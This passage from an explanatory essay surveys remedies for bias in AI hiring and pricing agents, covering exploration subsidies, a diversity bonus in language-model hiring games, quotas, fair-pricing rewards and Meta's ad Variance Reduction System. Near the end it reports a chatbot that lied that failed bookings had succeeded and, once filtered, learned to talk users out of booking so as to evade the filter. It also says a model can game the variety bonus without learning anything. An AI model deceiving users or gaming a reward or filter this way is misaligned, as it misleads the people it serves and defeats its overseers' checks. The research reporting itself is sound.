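Correct information can also widen a gap, as it did for women in the online hiring experiment by Bohren and colleagues. If the new information is more reliable for group A than for group B, an employer who hires only the top-ranked candidates may favour group A more than before.

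### Paying for exploration

Exploration addresses false beliefs that come from too few trials. Each firm in Komiyama and Noda's model hires only once, so it bears the cost of an experiment while later firms get the benefit. The remedy is to subsidize hiring from groups the firms know little about.

The size of the subsidy comes from the upper confidence bound, a standard method for bandit problems. For each candidate, the government calculates the highest skill that is plausible given the data, and pays the firm the difference between that figure and the firm's estimate. Suppose a minority candidate has an exam result of 5. Firms estimate that each exam point adds 0.3 to a minority candidate's skill, but with so few past hires, the true figure could plausibly be 1.1. The candidate's estimated skill is therefore 1.5, the highest plausible skill is 5.5, and the subsidy is 4. A majority candidate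 with a result of 4 has an estimated skill of 4.0 and a highest plausible skill of 4.2, so the subsidy is only 0.2. The firm now hires the minority candidate, since 5.5 exceeds 4.2. As data on hires accumulate, the plausible range narrows and the subsidy shrinks.

Komiyama and Noda prove that under this rule, both the skill lost to bad choices and the total subsidy grow roughly with the square root of the number of firms. Their improved version, the hybrid mechanism, stops paying once the range is narrow enough for ordinary variation among candidates to sustain learning. It loses skill at about the same rate, but its total subsidy hardly grows with the number of firms. Unlike the proof for the original subsidy, the proof for the hybrid assumes that the two groups are equally skilled.

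A company with its own hiring agent can make the agent choose by the optimistic figure until the estimates are precise enough, and it doesn't need a government to pay it to do so. The agent will make some worse hires at the start, and if B workers really do perform less well, those hires will only have confirmed it.

Komiyama and Noda also analyse the Rooney Rule, a National Football League policy that requires teams to interview minority candidates for senior jobs. In their version, each firm interviews two finalists, one from each group, and learns something new about both. The rule prevents permanent exclusion if interviews reveal enough for an underestimated candidate to win sometimes. But it denies an interview to the second-best majority candidate, who is often stronger than the best minority candidate when the majority is large. In simulations of 1,000 hires, ending the rule after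 100 hires lost less skill and produced fairer hiring than keeping it throughout.

The customer-service agent already complies fully with this rule, since it sees one finalist from each group at every vacancy, but it still never hires from B. An interview requirement helps such an agent only if the interview gives it new evidence.

### A bonus for variety

Wu and colleagues compared several ways to make language models explore in the hiring game, where all groups were equally good. Asking a model to reason in writing before it answered reduced sorting in most of the leading models, but the reduction was often small enough to be due to chance.

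They also raised the temperature to 1.5, which makes a model's output more random. Three of the four models showed no clear change, while Qwen's index fell to 0.91, still above the human figure of 0.84. Temperature has little effect on a firm preference. If a model gives one of two answers a 99.9 percent chance at temperature 1, it still gives that answer about a 99 percent chance at 1.5.

Appeals to fairness helped sometimes. The researchers told models to "try to be fair", gave them a system prompt that listed equality among their values, or described the city as one that valued diversity. None of these worked nearly as well as a bonus for variety. Under the bonus scheme, each hire earned the usual 1 or 0 plus

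bonus = 1 / (1 + earlier hires of that group for that class of job)

The first Tufa hired for one of the caring professions earned a bonus of 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.33. With this bonus, the index was lower than under random assignment for nearly every model and prompt, though Gemini's assignments remained biased.

This is partly because the bonus puts a model that gives each group its own class of job about 15 points behind one that spreads every group evenly. With ten vacancies in each of four classes, the first collects about 11.7 bonus points over the game and the second about 26.7. The expected score from successful hires is 36 points either way, so without the bonus the two would score the same on average.

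The bonus also rewards variety when groups differ. In the version of the game with unequal groups, always choosing the best group yields three more good hires than an even spread. The bonus is worth five times that gain, so a model that maximizes its total reward will give up three good hires out of forty. In a related test, where each group was suited to one type of job, Wu and colleagues confirmed that the bonus lowered the success rate.

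A model can collect the bonus by rotating through the groups without learning anything about them, so the lower index doesn't prove that the models' beliefs improved. If they didn't, the sorting could return when the bonus ends.

### Quotas and beliefs that come true

A hiring quota forces exploration, but it can also change how people prepare for work. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, study employers whose low opinion of a group discourages its members from becoming qualified, which makes the opinion true.

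For example, suppose a job is worth 100 to a worker, and workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A test clearly passes 30 percent of qualified workers and clearly fails 60 percent of unqualified ones. Everyone else gets an unclear result. Employers trust group A enough to hire its members with unclear results, but they hire members of group B only if they clearly pass.

| Group and policy | Hired if qualified | Hired if not | Share who qualify |
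| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| B, no quota | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| B, with a quota | 100% | 60% | 40% |

Qualifying raises an A worker's chance of a job by 60 percentage points, so the 60 percent of A workers whose cost is below 60 choose to qualify. It raises a B worker's chance by only 30 points. If a bad hire costs one and a half times what a good hire earns, employers earn the most by treating the groups differently, given how each group behaves.

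A quota now requires employers to hire B workers at the same rate as A workers, 76 percent. If B is a small minority, employers keep A's standard and lower B's until they are hiring some B workers who clearly failed. The share of B workers who qualify rises from 30 to 40 percent and stops there, because even unqualified B workers now have a 60 percent chance of being hired. Employers' low opinion of B remains accurate, an outcome Coate and Loury call patronizing. The quota can also succeed in this model. If 60 percent of B workers had qualified, employers would have met the quota with equal standards, and the stereotype would have vanished.

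The workers in Komiyama and Noda's study and the applicants in Wu and colleagues' study do not react to how firms treat them, so neither study can show which outcome a quota on agents would produce. Komiyama and Noda note that underestimating people would be more harmful if it discouraged them from training. This is a reason for the agent to explore early, before people respond to its mistake.

### Pricing agents with fairness in the reward

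Where discrimination earns reward, a company can change the reward. Researchers have tested this most fully for agents that set prices. Maestre, Duque and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Fair Dynamic Pricing*, simulated four groups of customers. Group 1 accepts much higher prices than group 2, group 3 buys more readily as the price rises, and group 4 ignores the price. The agent sees a customer's group and the current fairness of its prices, makes an offer, and receives

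reward = β_p exp(−(p − p_t)² / σ_p) + β_f exp(−(f − f_t)² / σ_f)

Here p is the price the customer accepts, or a penalty of −0.5 if the customer refuses, and f measures fairness. The targets are p_t and f_t, the two β values set how much each goal matters, and the σ values set how quickly reward falls away from a target. Fairness is a version of Jain's index, a measure that engineers use to check whether a network shares its capacity equally. For n groups, with g as a group's average price,

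f = (sum of (maximum price − g))² / (n × sum of (maximum price − g)²)

It equals 1 when all groups pay the same on average.

| What the reward included | Expected revenue | Fairness | Average price for groups 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price only | 2,485 | 0.62 | 5.8, 2.0, 9.5, 9.8 |
| Price, with a fairness target of 0.75 | 2,249 | 0.76 | 5.5, 2.1, 8.5, 6.6 |
| Price, with a fairness target of 0.90 | 2,031 | 0.88 | 5.6, 2.0, 6.6, 6.8 |
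| Fairness only | 995 | 0.99 | 2.7, 2.9, 2.6, 2.7 |
| Nothing (random prices) | 1,179 | 0.97 | 5.4, 5.5, 5.4, 5.5 |

The first row is accurate statistical discrimination learned from reward, since the groups do respond differently to prices. When Maestre and colleagues added the fairness term, fairness came close to both targets, and revenue fell by 9 percent for the lower target and 18 percent for the higher one. But even with a fairness index of 0.88, groups 3 and 4 paid more than three times as much as group 2, so whoever sets the target should look at the prices as well as the index.

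A profit-seeking company may not choose to give up 18 percent of its revenue. In *Fairness Incentives in Response to Unfair Dynamic Pricing*, Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2024) kept profit as the firms' goal and trained a separate agent to tax them. Each of the four simulated firms charged two groups of buyers the same price, and one group was more sensitive to price. The tax depended on the gap between the groups' purchase rates. The agent spent the tax revenue on subsidies for buyers, with about two thirds going to the underrepresented group.

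Average fairness, defined as 1 minus the gap in purchase rates, rose from 0.41 to 0.79, while average profit per customer fell from 2.77 to 2.51. For one firm, however, fairness rose only from 0.52 to 0.58, while profit fell from 2.87 to 2.00. The scheme also requires the tax authority to know each firm's purchase rates by group, but it would make competition work against discrimination, because unequal treatment lowers after-tax profit.

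Maestre and colleagues aim for equal prices, and Thibodeau and colleagues for equal purchase rates. These aims conflict, since a single price will exclude more of the group that can afford less. Thibodeau and colleagues cite a proof that no two of four common definitions of fair pricing can hold at once, so changing the reward means choosing one of them.

Limits on price gaps can also slow learning. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models*, require the gap between two groups' prices to stay below a set fraction of the gap that would maximize revenue. The seller must obey this limit from the start but can't know it without first learning demand. Lost revenue then grows with the number of sales periods to the power 4/5. If the cap is a fixed dollar amount, lost revenue grows with the square root of the number of periods.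 Ignoring constants, the losses over 100,000 periods would be 10,000 and about 316.

*Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* (Liu and Sun, 2025) deals with buyers who misreport their group to get a better price. The seller first charges both groups the same price, so nobody gains by lying and the seller learns how each group responds. It then lets the prices differ by up to a fixed cap. If buyers can see that the gap isn't worth the trouble of lying, they report their group honestly. In a test based on American mortgage data, the policy's revenue shortfall against a seller who knew everything in advance was 31 percent smaller than the benchmark's.

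### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The largest trial of such a remedy in a working system came from a lawsuit, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, the government alleged in June 2022 that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to choose who would see housing ads. Meta settled within days. It paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054, stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System.

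The system compares an ad's actual viewers with the people who could have seen it, weighted by how many ads of any kind they had seen in the previous 30 days. For each ad,

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |group's share of possible views − group's share of actual views|

If men and women each make up half of the possible views, but men receive 40 percent of the actual ones, the variance is 0.10. The system then raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reduce the variance. It measures the gap by group, using an estimate of race based on surname and postcode, but the part that adjusts each bid isn't given any individual's race or sex. Meta can therefore hide group membership from one part of a system and still measure disparities in the whole.

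The settlement set targets for the share of ads whose variance stayed within a given limit. In its first reporting period, the outside reviewer Guidehouse found that 89.7 percent of housing ads with more than 1,000 views had a variance within 0.10 for sex, against a target of 82.6 percent. For estimated race, 77.2 percent did, against a target of 72.2 percent. The Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026.

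These reports check Meta's calculations more than its system, because Guidehouse worked from aggregated data that Meta supplied. Its results matched Meta's exactly. Imana and colleagues tested the system independently by running 36 pairs of identical ads on Facebook for products such as hair care, golf and insurance. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched the system on.

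In all 18 pairs where the researchers measured variance by race, it was above 0.10 without the system and below 0.10 with it, falling below 0.05 in 15 of them. The result is somewhat circular, because the researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline and estimated it from the average audience of the ads with the system on. Still, ads with very different natural audiences ended up with similar ones.

With the system on, however, ads reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and each person reached cost 12 percent more. For the hair-care ad, which the researchers expected to reach mostly Black women, both groups saw the ad less in four of six comparisons. This is levelling down, where a gap closes because the better-off group loses and nobody gains. Lambrecht and Tucker's careers ad had shown that women can cost more to reach. Raising bids corrects the resulting imbalance, but under Meta's design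 the advertiser pays for the higher bids, so a fixed budget buys fewer views.

The system also appears weaker for job and credit ads, where the law doesn't require it and Meta extended it voluntarily. When Imana and colleagues relabelled the hair-care ad, the housing version reached an audience that was 43 to 44 percent Black, the job and credit versions 55 to 60 percent, and the unlabelled version 60 to 65 percent. They tested only one ad this way, on three audiences, but the job label made little difference each time.

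The settlement's targets also count views instead of people, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. And they give every ad the same weight regardless of its size, so in a sample of political ads, exempting the largest 19 percent would have left 79 percent of all views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues propose splitting an ad's budget between groups instead. In their tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at lower cost, so the extra expense came largely from Meta's design.

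### Cleaning or adding data

If an agent copied a preference from its training data, the natural remedy is to correct that data. For language models, it matters which stage of training the correction targets. In the OLMo model, cleaning the example answers would at best remove the half of the age penalty that came with them, while cleaning the pretraining text would require retraining the model from scratch.

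Data remedies are weaker against a bias that the reward keeps reinforcing. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into their chatbot's training, up to 75 percent of the total, but much of its harmful behaviour remained. The examples did improve its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

Before training, Williams and colleagues also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They tried a plain instruction, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the rejected conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

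In one setting, a booking assistant earned approval by telling users that a failed booking had succeeded. With filtering, it stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. In other settings, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from borderline ones.

These experiments involved gullible users and false bookings, so applying them to hiring is an extrapolation. If an agent gets more reward by avoiding B workers, a filter that removes openly biased decisions might teach it to reject B applicants for their address or an employment gap. The company would then have the same disparity and less evidence of its source.

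### Matching the remedy to the source

| Source | Remedy that addresses it | Harm from a mismatched remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inherited data bias | Retraining on corrected data, or reward training with enough exploration if the bias lowers reward | If the company only corrects the reward, a copied habit that costs nothing continues |
| False belief from too few trials | Exploration that ends when the estimates are precise | A permanent quota keeps costing strong candidates their chances after the error is gone |
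| Accurate statistical discrimination | Better information about individuals, or a fairness term whose cost the company accepts | Hiding individual records makes the agent rely more on the group, which hurts its best-qualified members |
| Taste carried by the reward | Taking customers' dislike out of the reward, or taxing the disparity | Exploration collects more biased ratings, and filtering may teach the agent to use proxies |

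A company that doesn't know the source can start with a limited period of exploration, judging the new hires by a measure of work that customers cannot influence. If B workers do as well as A workers on that measure but bring the agent less reward, the company should look at how customers' ratings enter the reward. If B workers do as well on both the measure and the reward, and the agent starts to hire them, the problem was probably a shortage of evidence, which exploration is already correcting. If the agent still avoids B workers after seeing those results, it probably needs retraining, since more of the same evidence is unlikely to change its choices.
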